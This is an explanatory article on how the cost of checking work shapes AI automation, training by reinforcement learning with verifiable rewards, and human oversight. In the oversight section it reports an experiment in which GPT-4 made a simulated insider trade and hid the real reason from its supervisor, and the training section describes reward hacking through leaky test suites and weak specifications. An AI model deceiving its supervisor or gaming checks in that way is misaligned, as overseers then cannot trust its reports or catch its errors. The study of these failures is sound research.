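# The Cost of Checking AI Output: How It Shapes What Gets Automated and What Can Be Overseen

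## What does it cost to check a piece of work?

Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is good enough for its purpose after it has been produced. The verifier is the person, program or model that gives the verdict. The verification cost is the working time, expertise and waiting needed to reach a reliable verdict, plus any harm risked by trying the work out. Artificial intelligence has made text, computer code and much else far easier to produce, but not all of it has become correspondingly easier to check. Economists, machine-learning researchers and people who work on AI safety have begun using this difference to explain things in their own fields.

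Engineers use "verification" more narrowly. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, separates validation (checking that the specification serves the people it is for) from verification (checking that the system meets the specification). The broad sense includes both, because work that meets a bad specification is still not good enough for the buyer.

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had for more than fifty years welcomed readers' reports of errors in the books and insisted on verifying them carefully. Readers with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now send reports faster than Knuth can read them. In *Moratorium* (2026), Knuth announced that reports sent after 25 November would go unread until an updated list of known errors was out. Someone had to read a random sample of recent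 reports to learn that the vast majority probably repeated earlier ones.

### The parts of the cost

Working time is the easiest part of the cost to measure. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations build test tasks from their own work. On 220 of these tasks, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do the job, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing an AI model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86, so checking cost about a quarter as much as doing the work. This estimate is rough because the professionals reported their own completion times, and the review times come from graders in a study, who did not have to take responsibility for the result.

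Expertise and delay are harder to price, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put both into one formula:

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S

Here t is the time until it becomes clear whether the work is good, S is the verifier's experience, and w(S) is the wage for that experience. A compiler reports an error in code within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment takes years to succeed or fail. Experience shortens the wait because experts can often predict the outcome, but it also costs more. A verdict from a reviewer with twice the experience and three times the wage costs one and a half times as much, and Catalini, Hui and Wu warn of a "verification cost disease" if experts' wages rise faster than their speed.

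The formula multiplies a wage by the whole waiting time because the person who approved the work is liable for any error that goes undetected during that time. This is a reasonable way to account for delay, but it makes the formula a poor guide to how many hours of labour a check needs, since an investor does not spend seven years checking a seven-year investment.

The formula has no term for the verifier being wrong. Any check lets through some bad work (a false positive), and each further reduction in that share costs more than the last. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), an economic model of a worker who may hand a task to an AI system, represents thoroughness as a number s between 0 and 1. Light checking catches obvious errors. Deeper checking means redoing the calculation independently, comparing with outside sources or calling in a specialist. In one of the model's example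 cost curves, s + s²/2, the last small increase in thoroughness costs twice as much as the first.

The expert graders in GDPval ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, at least one expert is wrong in each disagreement, so the average grader must be wrong in at least 14.5% of comparisons. But some comparisons may have no right answer, because competent people want different things from, say, a sales presentation, and spending more on graders would not settle those.

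Finally, checking can cause harm, because the quality of some work becomes clear only when it is used. A wrong dosage table can hurt a patient before anyone notices the error. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their cost figures leave out catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a human, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that included failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. For a few kinds of work, including some research on controlling advanced AI, a realistic trial may be too dangerous to run.

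### Doing and checking compared

The generation–verification gap is the difference between the effort needed to produce a piece of work and the effort needed to check it. Checking can take less effort than producing, or more. The AI researcher Jason Wei gave the standard examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, because the obvious way to check is to add them again. Proposing a new diet, such as "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years.

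Almost all of the diet's verification cost is delay, which is why cleverness on the verifier's part helps so little. The sudoku is cheap on every count at once: no expertise, no wait, no risk, hardly any chance of error. Most paid work lies somewhere between, and where it lies depends on what the verifier is looking for. Wei also offers the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write and which any layperson can quickly see is working. That holds for whether the pictures load. A layperson cannot see whether the site leaks passwords. (What happens to the gap when the producer is trying to fool the verifier is a question with its own literature in complexity theory.)

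Preparation can move a task from one group to another. Checking the final answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading someone else's program for mistakes is tedious, but a test suite (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the right ones) checks it in seconds. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei observes that for the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would save some effort, but the checker would still have to look up an obscure name.

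If preparation costs F and each later check costs c, the average cost over n checks is F/n + c, which approaches c as n grows. GDPval, for example, includes an automatic grader trained to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, five percentage points below their agreement with one another, so it gives fast, cheap verdicts with slightly more error. However, a mistake in an answer key recurs in every check that relies on it. Alperen Keles, a programming blogger, notes in an undated post on the limits of verifiability that two people would not write the same tests for the same system, so a test suite contains somebody's judgement of what counts as correct.

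### Verifier's law and Karpathy's version

Wei's interest in checking comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, a check scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The model can't learn this way unless its attempts can be scored.

Hence what Wei named "verifier's law" in July 2025: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task counts as verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

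1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions as better or worse, beyond passing or failing them.

"Law" and "proportional" overstate the precision of the claim, as nobody has a unit of verifiability. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If hard-to-check tasks seldom become benchmarks, a record of solved benchmarks is little evidence of how AI does on those tasks.

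Keles objects to the prediction with the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. Checking an answer takes only simple multiplication, but a wrong answer gives no information about how wrong it is, so Keles argues that a model has no known pattern to learn through practice. Wei's fifth property partly answers this objection. Where a check can only pass or fail, Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems. This works as long as the model gets some of them right, but a model just starting to learn gets none right when the numbers are very large.

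The idea is older than the current methods. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that a successful AI must be able to tell for itself whether it is working correctly, since otherwise a person has to check it and make any repairs. Under his "Verification Principle", an AI system can know only what it can verify itself. Wei's requirement is weaker, since it allows the trainer to do the checking.

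Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and a founding member of OpenAI, extended the claim from training to jobs in November 2025. *Verifiability* compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. One could have predicted which jobs those computers would take over by asking which consisted of steps a programmer could write down, such as typing and bookkeeping. For AI the better question is whether the result can be checked, or in Karpathy's words, "Software 2.0 easily automates what you can verify." The model must be able to practise the task, so the task must be resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are practical) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). The need to reset brings back the question of harm, which Wei's list leaves out, since a patient, unlike a chess position, cannot be reset. On Karpathy's account, AI can still improve at work that fails these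 conditions, but only by imitating people or through skills that happen to carry over from other tasks.

### Three verifiers

Wei and Karpathy both have in mind a check that runs during training. It may run millions of times, so each verdict has to cost almost nothing. A million verdicts would cost $86 million at the $86 price of GDPval's human reviews. Scattered mistakes do limited damage because they tend to average out, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the check consistently makes.

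By contrast, someone buying a single piece of work, such as a lawyer with a machine-drafted contract, needs only one verdict and can spend an hour on it, but has no answer key. Yegon Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes tasks that carry their own check, like a coding job that arrives with tests, from practice problems that only someone with the answers can mark. A model may be easy to train on the practice problems and then be given a new problem by a customer. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, observes in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are making is finished, but a person checking does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no clear point at which to stop. Each error found starts another round of correcting and rechecking.

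An overseer is responsible for all of a system's outputs and has to catch even very rare failures. People are bad at this. Feigh cites research on airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect nothing. To be 95% confident that serious failures occur less than once in 10,000 outputs, an overseer must review about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, that would take about 54,500 hours, or 27 years of full-time work for one person, assuming no review misses a failure.

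Random sampling also assumes that a checker who looks at a failure will recognize it. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, running a simulated stock portfolio, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed the real reason from its supervisor, though nobody had told it to deceive. Sampling is little help if the record of each trade looks fine.

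Checking the same task can therefore take different amounts of money and effort in training, in use and in oversight. Take a short program that sorts customer records. In training, a test suite checks it for a fraction of a cent. A shop owner who can't read code and has no tests must hire someone to check it or risk running it on real records. An overseer wants to know whether it does something harmful on one date in the year, which the tests may not cover. Other work can be easier to check in use than in training. A shop owner can tell at a glance whether a new logo is appealing, but a trainer would need a million such judgments.

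The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Scientists still know little about what goals a model has, if any, so much research uses a working definition, which the *Singapore Consensus 2026* gives as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." To apply this definition, an overseer has to verify whether the AI behaved as intended.

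### The thesis as four claims

The view that verification cost explains the course of AI runs together several claims, and some could be true while others fail.

1. Order of automation: organisations hand over work that is cheap to check before work that is expensive to check. It would count against this if firms widely automated work whose quality they cannot judge, or left easily checked work to people for other reasons.
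2. Order of learning: models improve fastest where an automatic check can score their attempts. Equally fast progress on tasks without such a check would count against it, and so would cheaply checked tasks on which training gets nowhere.
3. Difficulty of oversight: people lose the ability to supervise AI first where checking its work costs most. Methods that keep supervision reliable on expensive-to-check work would weaken the claim.
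4. One common cause: a single property of tasks, their verification cost, produces all of these patterns.

The claim of a common cause is the most ambitious, and a competing explanation already exists. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort that remains when AI does the work, and finds that it depends on how much of the task is new as well as how easy the result is to check. In that model, better checking reduces the effort per unit of new work, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task, because someone who knows an answer is wrong may still not know the right one.

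The claim also treats three different costs as one. The order in which AI learns tasks depends on the trainer's cost of checking, the order in which tasks are automated depends largely on the buyer's, and the difficulty of oversight depends on the overseer's. A single cause could explain all three only if these costs rise and fall together from task to task, and they don't for the program that sorts customer records.

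## Why would the cost of checking decide which work is handed to a machine?

A manager with a capable machine has three options for a task: give it to a person, give it to the machine and check the result, or give it to the machine and use whatever comes back. Let H be the cost of the person's work, G the cost of the machine's work and V the cost of a reliable check. The machine succeeds with probability p, and an error that nobody catches costs L. Assume for now that the person never makes a mistake and the check never misses one. The average costs are then:

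- human work: H
- checked machine work: G + V + (1 − p)H, because a person redoes the failures
- unchecked machine work: G + (1 − p)L

Checked machine work is cheaper than human work when

G + V < pH

Handing work to a machine is worthwhile only if the machine and the check together cost less than the human work they save. In GDPval, reviewing the work cost about a quarter as much as doing it, so if the machine's own cost is negligible, delegating and checking saves money once the machine succeeds on about a quarter of tasks.

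If those were the only two options, a high enough V would always keep work in human hands. But the manager can also skip the check. Checking is cheaper than not checking only when

V < (1 − p)(L − H)

The right-hand side is the chance of a failure multiplied by what the manager saves by catching it, which is the loss L minus the cost H of having the work redone.

Suppose H = 100, G = 2, p = 0.8, L = 300 and V = 50. Human work costs 100, checked machine work costs 2 + 50 + 20 = 72, and unchecked machine work costs 2 + 60 = 62. A check costs 50 but saves at most 0.2 × 200 = 40, so the manager still uses the machine but doesn't check its work.

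Better machines make this more likely. If p rises to 0.95, the most a check can be worth falls from 40 to 10. A check that costs 30 is then no longer worth making, even though one result in twenty is still wrong.

### When costly checking protects human work

Human work is the cheapest option only if checked and unchecked machine work both cost more. With p = 0.8, this happens when a check costs more than 78 and an undetected error costs more than 490. The table shows variations of the example, all with H = 100 and G = 2.

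| p | V | L | Human | Checked machine | Unchecked machine | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 300 | 100 | 72 | 62 | Unchecked machine |
| 0.80 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 72 | 202 | Checked machine |
| 0.80 | 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 112 | 202 | Human |
| 0.95 | 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 97 | 52 | Unchecked machine |

The last two rows describe the same task before and after the machine improves. The work passes from a person to an unchecked machine when p reaches about 0.9, and checking is not the cheapest choice at any value of p. So the claim that organisations hand over cheaply checked work first should hold mainly where undetected errors are expensive. Where errors are cheap, a manager who doesn't plan to check the output may hand over work that is very hard to check.

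Assuming that people make no mistakes makes human work look cheaper than it is. If the person in the third row makes a mistake one time in ten, human work costs 200 on average, and checked machine work, at 132, becomes the cheapest option.

The manager also has to know p and L, and usually learns p by checking some of the results. A manager who stops checking may not notice if the machine gets worse.

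The manager's firm may not pay all of L. Suppose an undetected error costs 1,000, of which the firm bears 300 and its customers bear 700. The firm faces the costs in the first row of the table, so it skips the check, even though the second row gives the full costs. Catalini, Hui and Wu build a model of the whole economy around this split.

### Three older accounts of the barrier

Economists studied the cost of measurement long before they studied AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to shift time from curiosity and creative thinking to the basic skills being tested, because only time spent on those skills would raise their pay.

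Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result is easiest to see in their model of a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can measure when the builder finishes but not how much attention the builder pays to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. On a flat fee, the builder is willing to put in a certain amount of effort and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for some of each. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on detail, so the builder puts all the effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract of this kind has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure the finishing date well.

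In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks into another. Some evidence suggests that firms do organise work around measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople or used independent ones.

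All of this concerns people, whose effort depends on what they are paid for. But it also shows a gap in the inequalities above, which assume that spending V gives a reliable check. A check that covers only part of the work's quality can be worse than no check, because the worker may change the work to suit it.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued instead, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, that computers replace people in tasks that consist of following explicit rules, whether mental or manual, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. Using data on American jobs from 1960 onwards, they found that computerisation went together with falling demand for routine tasks and rising demand for non-routine mental ones, even within single occupations.

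Checking hardly matters in this account. Sums are no quicker to check than to do, yet arithmetic was among the first work that computers took over. A correctly programmed computer has a p very close to 1, so (1 − p)(L − H) is close to zero and almost no check is worthwhile. The obstacle was G, which includes the cost of writing the program, because no amount of money will produce a program if nobody can state the rules.

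Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) describes a third obstacle when explaining why its own forecast might be too high. The paper multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each, and forecasts that productivity will rise by at most 0.66% over ten years. The inputs were early estimates of what AI could do, so the figure is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% might be too high because the early evidence came from "easy-to-learn" tasks, whereas in "hard-to-learn" ones the right decision depends on many details of the context and there is no objective measure of the outcome.

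That argument is about p, because a system with no clear outcomes to learn from stays unreliable, and an unreliable machine is a poor choice whether or not anyone checks it. Acemoglu's category also combines two properties that don't always occur together: dependence on context and the lack of a clear outcome. A decision about where to drill for oil depends heavily on context, but it eventually becomes clear whether the well produces oil.

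So economists have explained the barrier to automation by the difficulty of measuring performance, the cost of writing instructions, and the machine's reliability. Only the first resembles V. A task may stay with people for any of these reasons, and looking at the task alone will not always show which.

### One check for several steps

The inequalities also treat each task as separate, with its own check, but real work comes in sequences. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as an ordered series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, have AI do it and review the result, or pass the AI's output straight to another AI step. A run of AI steps with a single human review at the end is a "chain". In their example, a data scientist has AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then reads only the report.

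If any step in the chain fails, the person rejects the final output and the AI starts again. The expected human time is therefore

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to prompt the AI and review its final output once, and each q is the probability that one step succeeds. The number of steps doesn't appear in t. Reviewing the report takes the same time whether AI did two of the steps behind it or three, which makes checking a fixed cost of the whole chain.

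The saving can be large. In one example, a machine performs five steps and can retry after a failure. Each step costs 1 to run and 20 to check, and succeeds with probability 0.95.

- Checked separately: 5 × (1 + 20) / 0.95 ≈ 110
- Chained, with one check: (5 × 1 + 20) / 0.95⁵ ≈ 32

The chain fails 23% of the time, against 5% for a single step, but avoiding four checks saves more than the extra attempts add. With these numbers, the cost per step is lowest at about 12 steps per check. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the best length rises to about 36, so greater reliability makes checks less frequent, as it did for a single task.

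Chaining can also make it worthwhile to give a machine a step that a person could do more cheaply. Suppose a person could do the third of the five steps by hand for 5, whereas AI with its own check would cost about 22. Considered alone, the step should go to the person. But doing it by hand splits the chain in two, and each half then needs its own check, so the total cost rises from about 32 to about 54. Whether a step is automated can therefore depend on the steps around it, which makes it hard to predict automation by scoring tasks one at a time for how easy they are to check.

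The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, each step takes 5 units of time by hand or 1 unit per attempt with AI. The AI always succeeds at half the steps but succeeds at the others only 10% of the time. A ten-step job takes 30 units if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps all come first, because one chain then covers them.

Improvements in AI may then reduce costs only slightly at first and much more later. Another example has a short step that needs an expert and is hard for AI, followed by a long, simple one. While AI is mediocre, the firm keeps the expert and uses AI only for the simple step, and the total cost falls slowly from 18 to about 12.5 as AI improves. Past a certain quality, it is cheaper to have AI do both steps in sequence while one less skilled worker reviews only the end result, and the cost drops quickly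 towards 2. The expert, who was best able to notice a mistake in the hard step, no longer sees that step.

Whether that is safe depends on the model's most generous assumption, that the final review catches an error from any earlier step. This assumption can fail because a report built on the wrong data can still read well. If the review in the five-step example caught only half of the failed chains, about one in eight accepted results would be wrong. The apparent cost would also fall from 32 to 28 because the person would reject fewer attempts, so a cost comparison that left out undetected errors would favor the worse check.

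Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 American occupations from a government database, added ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to see which tasks people were using AI for. They used GPT-5-mini to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

The first prediction was that AI tasks would sit next to one another, and they do so more than chance would explain. The average unbroken run of AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, which is longer than when the researchers shuffled either the order of the tasks or the record of which ones used AI. The runs were still short, since an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of them were single tasks.

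The researchers also tested whether AI is used less when the tasks that suit it are scattered through an occupation. They measured scatter by counting the separate blocks of work in an occupation, with adjacent AI-suitable tasks merged into one block, and dividing by the number of tasks. Among occupations with the same share of tasks that AI could readily speed up, a rise of 0.1 in this measure went with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. The relationship was clear only under a broad definition of what AI could do, which includes tasks that need extra software.

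The last test compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before it did, and the same was true of the task immediately after. When the test compared only tasks within the same detailed category of work, the effect shrank to 4 or 5 points. In this narrower comparison, AI use two tasks away made no difference, as one would expect if chains are short.

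These results fit the model, but none of them measures checking. Adjacent tasks often use the same files and call for similar skills, so people might give them to AI together even if checking took no time or effort. Demirer and colleagues count reviewed and unreviewed uses of AI alike, so they cannot tell whether chaining tasks together let anyone skip a review. They also don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

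### Why delegation can change abruptly

So far a single manager has chosen both the machine and the check. In many workplaces an employee makes those choices privately and the employer sees only the outcome. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models this case. The employee chooses d, the probability of giving the task to AI, and s, the thoroughness of the check. On finding an error, the employee redoes the task by hand, and may get it wrong. The employee's expected benefit has the form

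f(s) × d + g

where g is the value of doing the task by hand and f(s) is the extra value of handing it over and checking with thoroughness s. The employee first finds the s that makes f as large as possible. If the result is even slightly above zero, the best d is 1, and if it is slightly below zero, the best d is 0. A small improvement in the AI, or in the employee's skill at checking, can therefore move someone from never using AI for a task to always using it.

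In the paper's illustration of how this can go wrong, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the employee and 26 more to the employer. For one employee, who is poor at spotting AI errors, doing the task takes 1.2 units of effort. Handing it over unchecked would save those 1.2 units but lose 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 in expected results, so the employee does the work by hand.

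If the AI's success rate now rises to 70%, handing the work over loses only 0.7, so the employee delegates everything and checks nothing. The overall success rate drops from 75% to 70%, even though the AI has improved and the employee chose sensibly and judged its accuracy correctly. The employer, who has more at stake, is worse off.

Better checking can do the same. If the AI is back at 65% and the employee gradually gets better at finding its errors, at some skill level the employee switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. At that point, the employee's check catches about a quarter of the AI's errors, which is enough to make delegation worthwhile for the employee but gives a success rate of only about 71.5%. The check would have to catch about 38% of the errors to restore the original 75%.

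The switch between unchecked and checked delegation is more gradual in this example. An employee who already delegates everything checks very little at first, then checks more as they slowly get better at it and more checking becomes worthwhile. The jumps occur when people stop doing the work themselves.

Those jumps are sharp because the model assumes that handing over the tenth task is as easy as handing over the first. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* also includes a version in which the cost of delegating rises with the square of d, so some employees delegate only part of their work and the change is gradual. A large organisation would probably see a gradual change anyway, because its employees would reach their switching points at different times. Other versions of the model suggest that an employer could make checked delegation more common by rewarding checks it can observe, and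 that employees who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much.

The paper shows how to estimate the model's quantities using data on clinicians reading chest X-rays, and works through one clinician's results. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right alone, the AI got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI's output got 15 right in about a third less time. Fitted to these figures, the model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would do better to read the scans unaided. But the clinician got only two fewer cases right with AI than alone, far too small a difference to show that this clinician did worse with AI.

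## How does a cheap check become a trained skill?

The inequalities above took the machine's success rate p as given. Developers raise p by training, and where a program can do the checking they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

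1. Sample: the model writes several answers to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Score: the check gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. Compare: the training program sets each score against the group's average.
4. Update: it adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The program repeats this over many problems, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. A widely used version of the comparison, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each answer an "advantage":

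A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are:

- pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The rarer outcome gets the larger adjustment. If only one answer had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65.

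The check scores whole answers, so it doesn't show which step made an answer right. Comparing the answers supplies some of that information. Suppose a bad habit appears in one of the two passing answers and in five of the six failures. Its total push is 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 ≈ −1.15, so training weakens the habit. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate every answer that passed, including any bad habits. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared the two methods on puzzles where a program could audit every step. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off with many invalid steps in its answers, while GRPO kept improving.

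### The edge of the model's ability

If all eight answers fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

At a success rate of 1%, all eight answers in a group are wrong 92% of the time. Fewer than 1% of groups have identical scores at a 50% success rate, but 92% do at 99%. Larger groups help, but even 64 answers will all be wrong about half the time when the success rate is 1%. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO, a problem's success rate q rises at a speed proportional to (q(1 − q))^1.5, so learning is about 127 times faster at 50% than at 1%. Keles's example of factoring very large numbers is at the bottom of this range of success rates.

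### What each part of the cost does to training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran one set of experiments with 128 problems per update and eight answers to each problem. Each update to the model therefore took 1,024 checks, which is why each check has to be nearly free.

Delay matters even when the check is free. If every update waits for its checks and a check takes a day, a thousand updates take nearly three years. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. Running checks in parallel also reduces the delay, so 1,024 one-second checks that would take 17 minutes in sequence take one second. Copying a test suite onto a thousand machines is far easier than building a thousand laboratory benches. Expertise is needed mostly beforehand,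 when somebody writes the answer key.

Noise takes a little algebra. Let f be the false-positive rate (the chance that a wrong answer passes) and m the false-negative rate (the chance that a right answer fails). The average rewards are then:

- right answer: 1 − m
- wrong answer: f
- difference: 1 − f − m

A perfect check gives a difference of 1. With f = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the difference is 0.7. When f and m add up to 1, passing carries no information about correctness, and when they add up to more than 1, training favours wrong answers. Rad and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting test results while training a small model to write Python. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

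In their model, this kind of noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends up. The slowdown is worst on hard problems. With the same f and m, a right answer passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so at a success rate of 1%, about 96% of the answers that pass are wrong. The model being trained still improves on average, because right answers pass more often than wrong ones, but it learns at about a sixth of the noise-free speed. At a success rate of 50%, it would learn at about 70% of the noise-free speed.

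All this assumes that the check errs at random, whereas a test suite with a gap in it passes the same faulty program every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy checks, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the check accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training on test suites that naturally let some wrong code through with training on stricter ones. The leaks inflated the training score by 8.37 points, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to real bugs, though the difference on held-out problems stayed within a margin fixed in advance. So a leaky check need not ruin the model, but the training score becomes a poor guide to what it has learned. (Scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure is called reward hacking.)

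### From human ratings to automatic checks

Reinforcement learning for chatbots began with human opinion. In the procedure that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people say which answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This already reduced the human work of checking, since a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgments could score any number of answers, although its scores only predicted what people like.

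For mathematics and code, developers could base the reward on whether the answer was correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published family of models, gave RLVR its name and used it as the final training stage. The models had first imitated worked examples, then gone through preference training, which used comparisons between their own answers and those of other language models. The finished models beat the best open models of their size, as well as GPT-4o mini, though that result reflects all the training stages and not RLVR alone. OpenAI also trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. With DeepSeek-R1 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that RLVR could start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, without first training it on worked examples. Habits such as rechecking a step or trying another approach grew stronger during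 training, and many people concluded that models could now discover new ways of reasoning.

The gains can be large where the check is strict. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its written specification. The pass rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the rise came from specifications so weak that a useless program could meet them. After Tan removed those tasks and let the model retry using the verifier's error messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, which is a more reliable measure of the gain.

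A check can also guide a search that leaves the model unchanged. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) as a clever form of guess-and-check: it proposes many solutions, scores them and keeps improving the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Any two valid attempts can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon, so the search can detect even small improvements. Fitting one problem too closely is normally a fault in machine learning, but here the method doesn't need to work on any other problem. Unlike RLVR, the search produces a solution rather than a model that can attempt new problems. Tan also used a check with an unchanged model, in a system that split proofs into parts and repaired them using a proof checker's messages. It solved 69.2% of a small test set, compared with 46.2% for repair alone.

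### Buying checks in advance

Outside mathematics, somebody usually has to build the check, and an industry now does this. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. The suppliers sell "environments" in which a model can act, and tasks to do in them, each with a prompt and a grader. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader compares the model's answer with the right one.

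| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of sites. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

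The trade kept growing during the year. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor, a supplier of human-labelled data, had bought Deeptune, an environment maker. In October, the start-up Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These prices are the F in the earlier formula F/n + c. If a model attempts a $1,000 task a thousand times, the preparation adds $1 to each check. The check is cheap because a developer has already paid for the preparation, so developers partly choose the cost of verification, and they consider what a skill is worth when they do. Mathematics and code came first, but Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work such as expense reports and customer records, even though it is harder to check. One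 thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that mathematical skill carries over less well to other work.

Paying more for a grader doesn't ensure that it measures everything it should. Many programs pass the same tests, and some are much better designed, but the tests don't measure design. Suppliers also struggle to supervise the experts who write tasks. Bad tasks are expensive because training on them uses computing, which one estimate puts at about $2,400 per task, more than most tasks cost to buy.

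Buyers look for tasks at the edge of the model's ability, as described above. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so a supplier may have another person try it without seeing the solution. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace it with a harder one.

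### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

A model that gets more answers right after RLVR may have learned something new, or it may have become more reliable at solving problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

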